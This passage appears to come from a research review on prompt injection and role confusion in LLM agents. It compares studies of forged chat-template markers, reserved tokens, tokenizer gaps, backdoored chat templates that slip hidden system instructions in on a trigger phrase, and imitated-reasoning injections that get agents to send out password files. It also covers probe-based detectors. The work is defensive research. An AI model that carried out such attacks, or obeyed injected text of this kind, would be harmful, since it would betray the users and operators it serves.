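| Model | Attack | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
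| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
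| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

On three of the four families, the reserved tokens account for 39 to 66 points of the attack's success. The extra tokens make almost no difference, since Reserved and Matched are always within two points of each other. Chance does not plausibly explain the large gaps. Zhan and colleagues compared the conditions case by case and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run, a test that all but the last one passed.

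They also checked whether breaking up words near the marker, instead of at the start of the response, would weaken the attack as much as splitting the marker did. Breaking up the words just before the marker changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. Doing the same to the words just after the marker had a larger effect on Llama, but its gap was still over 40 points.

On Llama and Seed-OSS, the forged template with split markers did worse than plain role names, so imitating the template's look without the reserved tokens gave the attacker no advantage.

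On Qwen3-8B, however, the forged template with split markers still beat plain words by 55 points on direct harm, so the model recognized the template mainly from its text. Capitalizing the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on the other models. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points on direct harm, so the reserved tokens matter within the Qwen family too.

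The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks. The attack succeeds less often on this benchmark to begin with, so its success rate has less room to fall. On the banking tasks, splitting the markers lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 22.5% to 6.7%, a reduction of about two thirds.

### The vector behind a reserved token

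To test whether the learned vector behind the reserved id is responsible for the gap, Zhan and colleagues left the token sequence alone and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. They did this for all 510 direct-harm cases:

| Vector at the marker positions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
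| Average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| No replacement, markers split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The attack on Llama worked almost as well when the marker's vector was replaced with that of an unrelated reserved token, so it does not depend on the exact marker. It also worked with the vector of one ordinary token, but poorly with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. The Qwen3-8B results are similar for reserved tokens, but they are weaker evidence because they span only ten points. An attacker who can only send text could not make these replacements, which are made inside the model.

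Instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers requests, appears to give the reserved tokens much of this influence. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with their untuned versions. Untuned models don't reliably end a message, so the researchers could not count tool calls. They used logits instead, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each prompt they subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's, and measured how much reserved markers raised the difference compared with split ones:

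| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Raising a logit difference by x multiplies the odds of one tool over the other by eˣ. After tuning, reserved markers roughly doubled the odds of the attacker's tool on Qwen3-8B (e^0.68 ≈ 2) and multiplied them by about 2,500 on Qwen3-1.7B (e^7.82). The size of the effect varied greatly, but tuning moved all three models in the same direction.

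Zhan and colleagues suggest that this happens because reserved markers appear only at genuine message boundaries during tuning. The model can learn to treat the marker's vector as a sign that a new message with instructions has begun. That would also explain why the forged marker works, since it has the same vector as a genuine one. Training a model with markers used differently would test this more directly, but they did not do so.

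Reasoning makes up for a missing reserved token on some models. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the success rate on direct harm with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved markers rose slightly, so the gap between them grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Qwen3-8B apparently needed its reasoning to recognize from the text alone that a new message had begun. Reasoning helped the attacker, but turning it off would not protect a system that lets reserved tokens through. On GLM-4.5, most of the success with split markers also disappeared without reasoning, but that rate was already low, so the gap changed by only two to four points.

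### An earlier study that found no effect

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that forged templates draw the model's attention away from the original content and towards the forged messages. They also split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%, according to Zhan and colleagues. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags, not on reserved tokens.

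Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own cases. They wrote the beginning of a tool call for the model and read off the probability that the attacker's tool would come next, out of the tools on offer. Like Deng and colleagues, they used only cases where the forged template had worked and a plain injection had failed:

| Model | Reserved markers | Markers split into characters |
|---|---|---|
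| Qwen3-8B | 99.998% | 99.860% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.52% | 55.72% |

For Qwen3-8B, the probability also barely changed. But when the model wrote its own answer, the same split lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points. In the selected cases, the probability started so close to 100% that it could stay almost the same even if the model's behaviour changed a lot.

Because the measurement starts in the middle of a tool call, it also prevents the model from reasoning about the text first or answering the user without calling a tool, both of which are possible in a real run. With reasoning off and the markers split, Qwen3-8B made no tool call in 64% of the cases, and the measurement would miss all of these.

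Qwen3-8B was also an unlucky choice for this question, because it relies more on the text of the markers than the other models Zhan and colleagues tested. The same measurement on Llama would have shown a 40-point effect.

### Tool markers that the usual setting misses

The usual mitigation is the Hugging Face option for splitting special tokens. It encodes a forged system marker as ordinary tokens, as in the Split condition, but it applies only to tokens that the tokenizer's configuration declares special. Many models also have single tokens that mark the start and end of a tool call or tool response. The configuration often lists these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the option leaves them whole and gives no warning.

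Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers met their requirements. They grouped models whose tokenizers behave identically, which left 67 configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the 400 models, the option missed at least one token of the tool protocol, in which they include the markers around a model's reasoning. It missed between one and 19 such tokens in each affected configuration, with a median of four.

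| Models | Tool-protocol tokens that the option misses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 and small Qwen3.5 models | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

These counts cover only tokens that an attacker could insert by typing their text in a message. They do not measure how many systems are open to attack, because some developers use other protection, and those who leave the option off let all the markers through, including the special ones.

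An attacker can use the missed tokens to end the genuine tool response and start a forged one. On the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested, this attack succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 points more often when the markers were reserved tokens than when they were split into several tokens. But the forged tool response succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system message, which makes sense because tool responses have the lowest rank of any role.

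The missed tokens matter most for an agent that reads many outside documents. If an invoice can contain text that looks like the end of one tool response and the start of another, the supplier could use it to forge a second invoice. The forged response can make the assistant report the wrong debt without containing any instructions.

Zhan and colleagues propose a more thorough fix. Their encoder converts the trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt separately, and for the untrusted parts it turns off the search for all markers, regardless of how they are labeled in the configuration. The developer's software has to track which parts came from outside and join the parts as token ids. If it joins them as text and runs the ordinary tokenizer again, the tokenizer will turn the forged markers into reserved tokens.

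A developer who skips the search by calling the tokenizer's inner byte-pair program directly also skips the steps that prepare the text. Without those steps, the program drops leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for emoji. Tests with the markers alone wouldn't reveal the fault, because the markers use only basic characters, but a test with an accented supplier name might.

The full encoder changed no tokens in 545 ordinary AgentDojo tool outputs. Agents completed 69.0% of the user tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The encoder would change the tokens of a document that quotes chat template markers, but not its text.

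This fix doesn't stop an attacker who adapts to it. Zhan and colleagues searched for substitutes that contain no reserved tokens but have a similar effect. They chose the best one for each model on one set of direct-harm cases and tested it on another:

| Model | Without the fix | With the fix, best of six substitutes chosen in advance | With the fix, best substitute from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
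| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The search recovered most of the lost success on every model, and came within 1.6 points of the original rate on GLM-4.5. The fix is still worth using, since it takes little effort and stops attackers who copy the published template. But changing the tokenizer does not change what the model has learned, so the model can still respond to other text as it would to a genuine marker.

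All of these results come from open models that the researchers ran themselves. A company that uses a model through a provider's API can't choose how the provider encodes its text, and often can't find out how the provider does it. A low attack rate on such a service could therefore reflect the tokenizer settings as much as the model's resistance.

### When the template and the software disagree

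A chat template is a program, so it can also fail in the ways programs do. In the simplest case, the prompt has the wrong markers, which Hugging Face warns can make a model perform much worse. The vLLM project's work on Kimi K2 shows how even the correct template can produce a faulty prompt.

The test had 4,000 requests, about 1,300 of which led to valid tool calls on Moonshot AI's own service. On vLLM 0.11.0, the same model made only 218. vLLM traced the failures to three faults:

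| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| vLLM did not pass on the setting that opens the assistant's message | The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued in plain text |
| vLLM turned an empty message into a list, but the template expected a string | The template printed the list's Python code into the prompt |
| vLLM's parser accepted only one form of tool-call id | The software threw away valid calls when the model wrote the id differently |

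The first fault was a side effect of a security measure in vLLM, which passes a template only the settings that the template's function explicitly declares. Kimi's function accepted this setting without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The third fault came partly from data in the prompt. If the conversation history contained ids from another system, Kimi K2 sometimes imitated them. Moonshot AI's service avoids this by rewriting old ids before the model reads them.

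After the fixes, valid calls rose to 971 according to the post's text, or 1,007 according to its table. More than 300 calls still failed, often because the model called a tool that appeared in the conversation history but was no longer available. Moonshot AI's service prevents such calls by restricting the tokens the model can produce, so the remaining difference between the two services isn't all due to the template.

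Someone who tested only the vLLM version might have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at calling tools. Before blaming the model, a developer should print the finished prompt and compare it with the provider's example, including the end of the prompt and any empty messages. If the text looks right, the developer should check the token ids next, because the text doesn't show whether a marker is reserved.

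### Tampered templates

A template that someone has altered on purpose is harder to notice, because it can work normally most of the time. Many people who run open models use files in the GGUF format, which combines a model's weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. These files often come from volunteers rather than the model's provider. The volunteers compress the published model so that it runs on smaller computers, then upload the result. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 180,000 collections of such files, with 3,130 different chat templates.

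In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how a dishonest uploader could tamper with prompts without changing the model's weights. They added fewer than ten lines to a template to check the user's latest message for a certain everyday phrase. If the phrase appears, the template inserts an instruction at the start of the system message, where the user never sees it. Otherwise, it produces the same prompt as the original template.

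In one test, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, with 500 questions in each condition. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. Accuracy did not change meaningfully when the phrase was used with a clean template, or when the altered template was used without the phrase. The drop is not evidence about what the models know, because they were following an instruction in the role they are trained to obey. The test shows how completely a template's author can control a model without retraining it.

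They also tested the method on AgentDojo, with an attacker's task in the hidden instruction. With the phrase in the user's request, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Mistral-8B, 69% on GPT-oss-20b and 19% on Qwen3-8B. Without the phrase, the rate was below 1%. When the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model had usually reasoned only about the user's task or run out of tokens before it finished reasoning, rather than refused. AgentDojo's defence of marking tool output had no measurable effect, because the instruction was not in the tool output.

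*BadTemplate* (2026) independently describes the same weakness, which lets whoever controls the template add text to the system prompt without the user's knowledge. It proposes using a second language model to inspect templates for hidden instructions.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with altered templates to Hugging Face, then removed them after the test. The site's automatic security checks raised no warning, because they search for malware and unsafe code, and the altered template contained only normal template commands and an English sentence. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

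A change to the template is readable, unlike a change to the weights. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the provider's official version. They consider this comparison impractical for a whole platform, because many people change templates for good reasons, such as adding a company's own instructions or fixing faults like those in Kimi K2's template.

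A single company has an easier job. If the accounts department runs its assistant on a downloaded model, the department can take the template from the model provider's page instead of the uploader's file. It can then record any changes it makes and refuse to load a file whose template differs in any other way.

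## How models decide who is speaking

If the accounts department uses the provider's own template and keeps reserved tokens out of its suppliers' text, the last genuine marker before the text of Hallam Paper's invoice determines the role of every sentence in it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can find that marker with two layers. Large models have dozens of layers, yet they still wrongly treat sentences in tool output as requests from the user.

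Researchers call this mistake role confusion. An attack that causes it by imitating another role's markers or style is role spoofing.

Edelman and colleagues trace the mistake to the way models learn. In ordinary conversations, the correct rule is only one of several that give the right answer. A model can also judge by content, since users tend to write short requests and tools tend to return JSON. Or it can judge by structure and look for the nearest text that resembles a marker, which in ordinary conversations is always a genuine one. The rules disagree only when someone plants misleading text in a message:

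| Rule the model follows | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust anything that looks like a marker | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust only genuine markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Training on ordinary conversations covers only the first of these situations, so it never corrects a model that has learned one of the wrong rules.

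### Shortcuts learned in training

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found two such wrong rules in a small model, Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned it on about 2,300 examples, none containing attacks, to treat the system message as the task and the user message as data. In one example, the system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The model had to reply "Hypothetical" instead of speculating about immortality.

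They then tested the model on attacks from online games in which players try to trick a model into revealing its instructions or granting access. The table shows the share of attacks that the model resisted:

| Version of the model | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| After training | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
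| After training with swapped examples | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The first round of training taught the model to follow the kinds of task that appeared in its training data, such as checking grammar, whichever role they came from. It had seemed to learn the roles themselves, but its answers hardly changed when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The last row shows the effect of adding swapped examples to the training data, which meant the type of task no longer indicated the role.

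The retrained model used a different shortcut, obeying whatever came first. With only the main instruction in the system message, it resisted every case of one simple attack. When general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" came before that instruction, it resisted fewer than half. Putting the same remarks after the instruction reduced its resistance much less. To rule out the wording as the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced the remarks with blank tokens. In another test, they left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers that mark the order of the tokens. In both tests, the further the instruction was from the start, the less likely the model was to treat it as an instruction.

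They suspect that models neglect the markers because pretraining text contains so few of them. Retraining the markers' vectors barely helped, raising resistance on TensorTrust Extraction from 33% to 35%. Leaving a gap in the position numbers between system and user tokens raised resistance on the same attacks to 62%, though it lowered resistance on Gandalf Summarization from 90% to 85%. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, with d = 512 for Llama. This changes the position of every user token, whereas a marker changes only the boundary.

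Another of their tests suggests that training against attacks may not teach roles at all. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to resist injections, then added a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. A developer is entitled to lift restrictions and a user is not, so the model should respond differently depending on the role:

| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user message | Refusals with the sentence in the system message |
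|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

After fine-tuning, the role made almost no difference. The model had apparently learned to resist the sentence itself. An attacker could get past that kind of defence with a sentence not in the training data.

### Role probes

Wang and colleagues inferred what the models had learned from their answers. Ye and colleagues looked inside the models instead, at the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Their role probe is a simple classifier that reads a hidden state and returns a probability for each role. For a token t with hidden state h, they define

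Userness(t) = P(user | h)

and likewise Toolness for tool output and CoTness for the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought.

If such a probe were trained on ordinary conversations, it could learn to tell roles apart by style instead of by their markers, because user messages differ from tool output in both. Ye and colleagues therefore put each of 250 passages of web text inside the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in every role, so the probe could learn only how the markers change the hidden state.

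They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, with gpt-oss-20b as the model. In one version the labels were correct, in another they were missing, and in the last the whole conversation was inside a single user message. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role:

| Labels | Reasoning as reasoning | User's text as user | Assistant's text as assistant |
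|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything labelled as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The reasoning in the last row had a Userness of only 2% even though it was labelled as user text, so the label did not decide its role. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style overrides the label when the two conflict.

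A repeat of the test used 200 conversations on four open models, this time with users' text inside tool markers, as in a prompt injection. The text's Userness was 76% to 88%, only 3 to 12 points lower than inside the correct markers.

For system messages, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of a prompt registered as almost 100% system text, while a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens later registered as only about 5%. This fits the second shortcut Wang and colleagues found. The readings also helped predict behaviour when system and user instructions conflicted. Given one conflict in which the model would follow the user's instruction and one in which it would not, the ratio of Systemness to Userness ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

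Probe readings alone are limited evidence. A probe's probabilities must add up to 100% across the roles it was trained on, even for text without a label, and the probe may respond to a trace of style that doesn't affect what the model obeys. Ye and colleagues therefore also tested whether the readings correlate with successful attacks.

### Imitated reasoning and declared roles

In their main test of agents, the agent had to summarize a Wikipedia page and could run commands on a computer that held a file of passwords. The page's source contained a hidden instruction to send this file to an outside server. Most models followed the instruction in 0 to 2 of 100 attempts, but gpt-oss-20b followed it in 26.

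Ye and colleagues then added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that sending the file was allowed. The attack's success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model they tested. Models learn to act on the conclusions of their reasoning, so text that passes for reasoning gets less scrutiny than a request. Across these attacks, the imitated reasoning averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness, even though all of it arrived as tool output. The same technique also made models comply with harmful requests in ordinary chats far more often.

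In a test of style on the chat benchmark, a second model rewrote each piece of imitated reasoning as normal prose but kept the argument, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. A loss of persuasiveness is unlikely to explain the drop, because absurd justifications had worked about as well as plausible ones. Among smaller changes, turning the clipped, fragmentary sentences into standard ones lowered success to 26%, and replacing just the phrase "The user" lowered it to 42%.

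Ordinary injections imitate a user, and users have no uniform style to remove. To study these injections, Ye and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and placed it in 212 different text wrappers. Some wrappers were plain statements that a user, a tool or the assistant had written the instruction. Others used the message formats of other models, and some were meaningless filler. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

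Userness predicted success even in a logistic regression that controlled for the stated role, with a coefficient of 6.01. The control matters because wrappers that name the user might be more persuasive whatever the model's internal reading. With the stated role unchanged, an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601). This supports the link between role confusion and obedience, but only for one model, which was unusually easy to attack with ordinary injections. Other features of the wrappers could have affected both Userness and success.

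### Role spoofing against current models

An agent may ignore an injected request because it recognizes the source, or because it would refuse the request from anyone. A plain attack success rate mixes the two. Edelman and colleagues separate them by first measuring how often the model carries out the same task for a real user:

ratio = success rate when injected / success rate when the user asks

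If a model treated the forged message as real in a fraction q of cases and ignored it in the rest, this ratio would equal q. The ratio therefore roughly measures how often the model treats a forged message as the user's.

The tests used office tasks from AgentDojo, with more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task for each model. The injected text imitated both the structure and the content of a conversation. It made the tool's output appear to end, then added a fake answer from the assistant, a fake request from the user, and a fake tool call with its output. Its markers were ordinary tokens, not reserved ones.

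| Model, by ratio | Ratio | Success when injected | Success when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Claude Opus 5 probably does not obey forged users more often than real ones, since the margin of error for its ratio includes 100%. The ratio should not replace the success rate. In the table, Opus 5 has a higher ratio than Sonnet 5 but carried out fewer of the injected tasks, because it refuses more of them even when a real user asks.

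Edelman and colleagues obtained these results by inserting the attacker's text into the tool output without escaping any characters, so its line breaks and quotation marks reached the model unchanged. AgentDojo normally writes tool output as YAML, which escapes such characters, so its usual scores are not comparable with these. Escaping reduced the effect in an additional test, but most of it remained in three of the four combinations of model and format. The ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6% with YAML and 82.6% with JSON. On Claude Opus 5, the attack failed with YAML but reached a ratio of 83.6% with JSON.

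They also built a simpler test from 24 short tasks, such as reading an e-mail and adding the meeting it mentions to a calendar. Any task could be the user's request or the attacker's, so the attacker's requests were no more suspicious than the user's. The attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of the six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did no better than most of the models in AgentDojo, so its resistance here may depend on the setting.

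### The "who said what" tests

Imitating a whole conversation leaves it unclear which part of the imitation works. To find out, Edelman and colleagues gave models a finished conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it exactly once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compared the scores the models gave to "Yes" and "No". The models did not have to carry out any task, so a refusal could not obscure a mistake.

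They ran the test with two kinds of conversation:

| Test | Text in the messages | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | Real agent conversations | Several messages joined into one, without imitated markers |
| Imitated structure | Random web text, which gives no hint of the role | Imitated markers around part of a message |

Imitated structure misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4, by contrast, made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitated structure.

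Edelman and colleagues tried several styles of imitated marker on each model and reported the most effective one, which makes structure look somewhat stronger in the comparison. The GPT-5.4 result is therefore more convincing evidence of a preference than the Gemini result. The models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. The test shows that models use both cues, but it does not give a fixed proportion for any model.

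### What training against attacks changes

The difference between models may come from their training. Edelman and colleagues explored this with a very small transformer and an artificial language. Users and tools in this language drew their words from different distributions, and the model's replies depended on which of the two had just spoken. Training had three stages:

1. **Pretraining:** 90% of the conversations had no markers, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens.
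2. **Instruction tuning:** all conversations had genuine reserved markers.
3. **Training against attacks:** half of the conversations included a message with words from the wrong distribution, and the model had to follow the marker instead.

After the second stage, the model handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and resisted imitated markers, but misleading content fooled it. It relied mostly on the words of the previous message. After the third stage, it resisted misleading content, but imitated markers fooled it. An attack that combined the two worked after both stages.

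The second and third stages contained no imitated markers. A model that relies on anything resembling a marker would make the same predictions there as one that relies only on reserved tokens, so nothing in the training favours the reserved-token rule, which is the correct one.

To see whether this also happens in a real model, Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against misleading content and one against imitated markers. They tested both on attacks that had not appeared in training. The table shows how often each version named the role correctly:

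| Test | Original | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked against its own kind of attack but helped very little against the other. This could explain why a model that resists well-known injections still obeys a forged conversation. Training against imitated markers did carry over fully to marker styles the model had not seen, which is somewhat encouraging. A copy trained against both kinds of attack might do well, but the experiment did not include one. The tests only asked the model to name roles, so they don't show how the fine-tuned copies would behave as agents.

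### Using probes to detect role spoofing

The software that assembles the prompt has access to the true role of every message. If it could also detect which role the model has inferred, it could raise an alarm whenever the two differ.

Edelman and colleagues first asked the model who had sent a passage, which detected every forgery in their test. When they added a line to the injected text telling the model how to answer such questions, detection fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

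They then trained a role probe to distinguish tool output from other text. For training, they generated whole conversations of random tokens in which the role changed from message to message, whereas Ye and colleagues had put single passages inside markers. The detector flags a tool's output if any single token in it looks too much like text from another role, so an attacker can't lower the score by surrounding the forged request with harmless text. The added line that had defeated the direct question didn't stop the probe from catching every forgery in that test.

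On a wider set of attacks, the probes caught more than 99%, and they raised no false alarms on 2,156 harmless conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.14%, or about one conversation in 700. The probes did better than probes trained on examples of injections and the best of more than 100 probes built by the earlier method. The test included only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. This is reasonable for a detector of role confusion, but it means the catch rate can't be fairly compared with those of detectors that have to flag every injection.

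Only someone with access to the model's hidden states can use the method, which means the provider or a company that runs an open model itself. The method also can't detect an injection that involves no role confusion. If Hallam Paper's note contains a false claim that the company has changed its bank account, the model may treat the claim as true while correctly attributing the note to a tool.

An independent test of a related probe gave weaker results. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors that use a model's internal state on 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Three of the detectors show the pattern:

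| Detector | What it measures | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-confusion probe | How far outside text resembles a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | How far attention moves away from the trusted task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

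Across all attacks, the role-confusion probe scored only 0.707 on Qwen3.6 and 0.770 on Gemma 4. But it did better on the attacks that succeeded, while PIShield did better on those that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognize and therefore refuse, while a subtler one leaves fewer signs that the model recognized it and more signs that it influenced the model.

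Their results do not contradict those of Edelman and colleagues. Gupta and Tembey adapted the older kind of probe and measured how closely text resembled system messages, although many injections imitate a user. They also put the outside text in the user's message instead of a tool message, and many of their attacks openly told the model to ignore its instructions without imitating any role. The comparison shows that a probe for role confusion would be a poor general detector of injections.

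### Three explanations compared

Studies of role confusion seem to disagree about its cause. Ye and colleagues attribute it mainly to style, and Edelman and colleagues to a mixture of content and structure. Zhan and colleagues kept the text of forged markers fixed and changed only their token ids. They attribute most of the attack's strength to the reserved token's vector in three of four model families.

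| | Ye and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Open models for the probes, mostly OpenAI models for the attacks | Current closed models, with Qwen and Gemma for training and probes | Open models that the researchers ran themselves |
| Main measure | Probe readings and attack success | Success relative to a real user, and answers about who wrote a passage | Change in attack success when only the encoding changes |
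| Attacker's text | Imitated reasoning or declared roles | Imitated conversation in ordinary tokens | One forged template per family, with and without reserved tokens |

Much of the disagreement with Zhan and colleagues comes from differences in threat model. They measured how much less successful an attacker is when the tokenizer stops producing reserved tokens from outside text. Edelman and colleagues assume this protection is already in place, and the attack by Ye and colleagues imitates reasoning and needs no markers. So reserved tokens can account for most of one attack's success even though a different attack succeeds without them.

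The quality of the imitation probably also affects whether the attack succeeds. Zhan and colleagues used a short forged template, which succeeded less often than plain role names on Llama-3.1-8B when its markers were encoded as ordinary tokens. Edelman and colleagues forged a longer exchange containing a request phrased like a real user's, so it resembled user input in both content and structure. They argue that the attack works without reserved tokens when the attacker implements it correctly. The longer forgery may explain their higher success, but they also used different models, and neither study tested it on Llama or GLM-4.5 with both reserved and ordinary tokens.

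The disagreement over whether models identify the speaker by style or by a mixture of cues is partly about terms. Ye and colleagues count declared roles among the cues that override labels, and the five wrappers with the highest Userness all imitated the layout of a chat message, which Edelman and colleagues would call structure.

However, style does not dominate in every model. Ye and colleagues showed that it does in four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put a whole conversation inside one user message, they created almost the same situation as the misleading-content test, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash made hardly any mistakes. Their probes can't be used on a closed model such as Gemini.

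The measures also capture different things. In the probe readings, users' text kept at least 76% of its Userness inside a tool message, yet most models in the agent test followed almost none of the ordinary injections. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training, which has taught the models to recognize common attacks and refuse them even when they get the role wrong. The "who said what" test avoids that complication, but a model's answer to a question about a passage may not match how it treats the passage during a task.

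None of the studies shows how style, imitated structure and token encoding combine to influence a single model. Testing this would require varying the three independently across one set of injected requests, and recording probe readings and the agent's actions for each version. Researchers could do this on an open model such as Qwen3.5-27B. On closed models they can vary only the text, and they have to trust that the provider's tokenizer keeps imitated markers as ordinary tokens.

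## Marking untrusted data so that the model does not obey it

The company's problem with the note from its supplier, Hallam Paper, resembles SQL injection, which database programmers have largely solved. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010. The attacks are rare today because parameterised queries became the usual way to pass values to a database. If developers could mark the note as data just as reliably, the assistant could read it safely.

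The argument against this hope has three steps:

1. A database engine reads a query by a fixed grammar, so a correctly escaped value can't become a command.
2. A language model doesn't read its prompt by a fixed grammar.
3. Escaping therefore protects the structure of the text, but it doesn't determine what the model does.

Parameterised queries support the first step. They are more dependable than escaping by hand, which requires a programmer to handle every special character correctly in every query. But they protect only the database engine. The database will store a note addressed to an AI assistant like any other text, and the danger returns when another program reads it.

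A tokenizer can guarantee that nothing in an untrusted document, such as an invoice, becomes a reserved token. That rule is as strict as any in SQL, but it doesn't control how the model interprets the text. A database engine has only one way of reading a query, while a model has learned several ways of reading a prompt, and nothing guarantees that it will use the right one.

Escaping can still affect a model. Once a program has escaped the line breaks, a forged message no longer starts on its own line. In tests by Edelman and colleagues, escaping stopped the forged conversations in one of four combinations of model and format. A tool should always escape data, since doing so adds only a few tokens and parsers need it anyway, but a developer can't tell in advance which attacks it will disrupt.

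### Fixed and random delimiters

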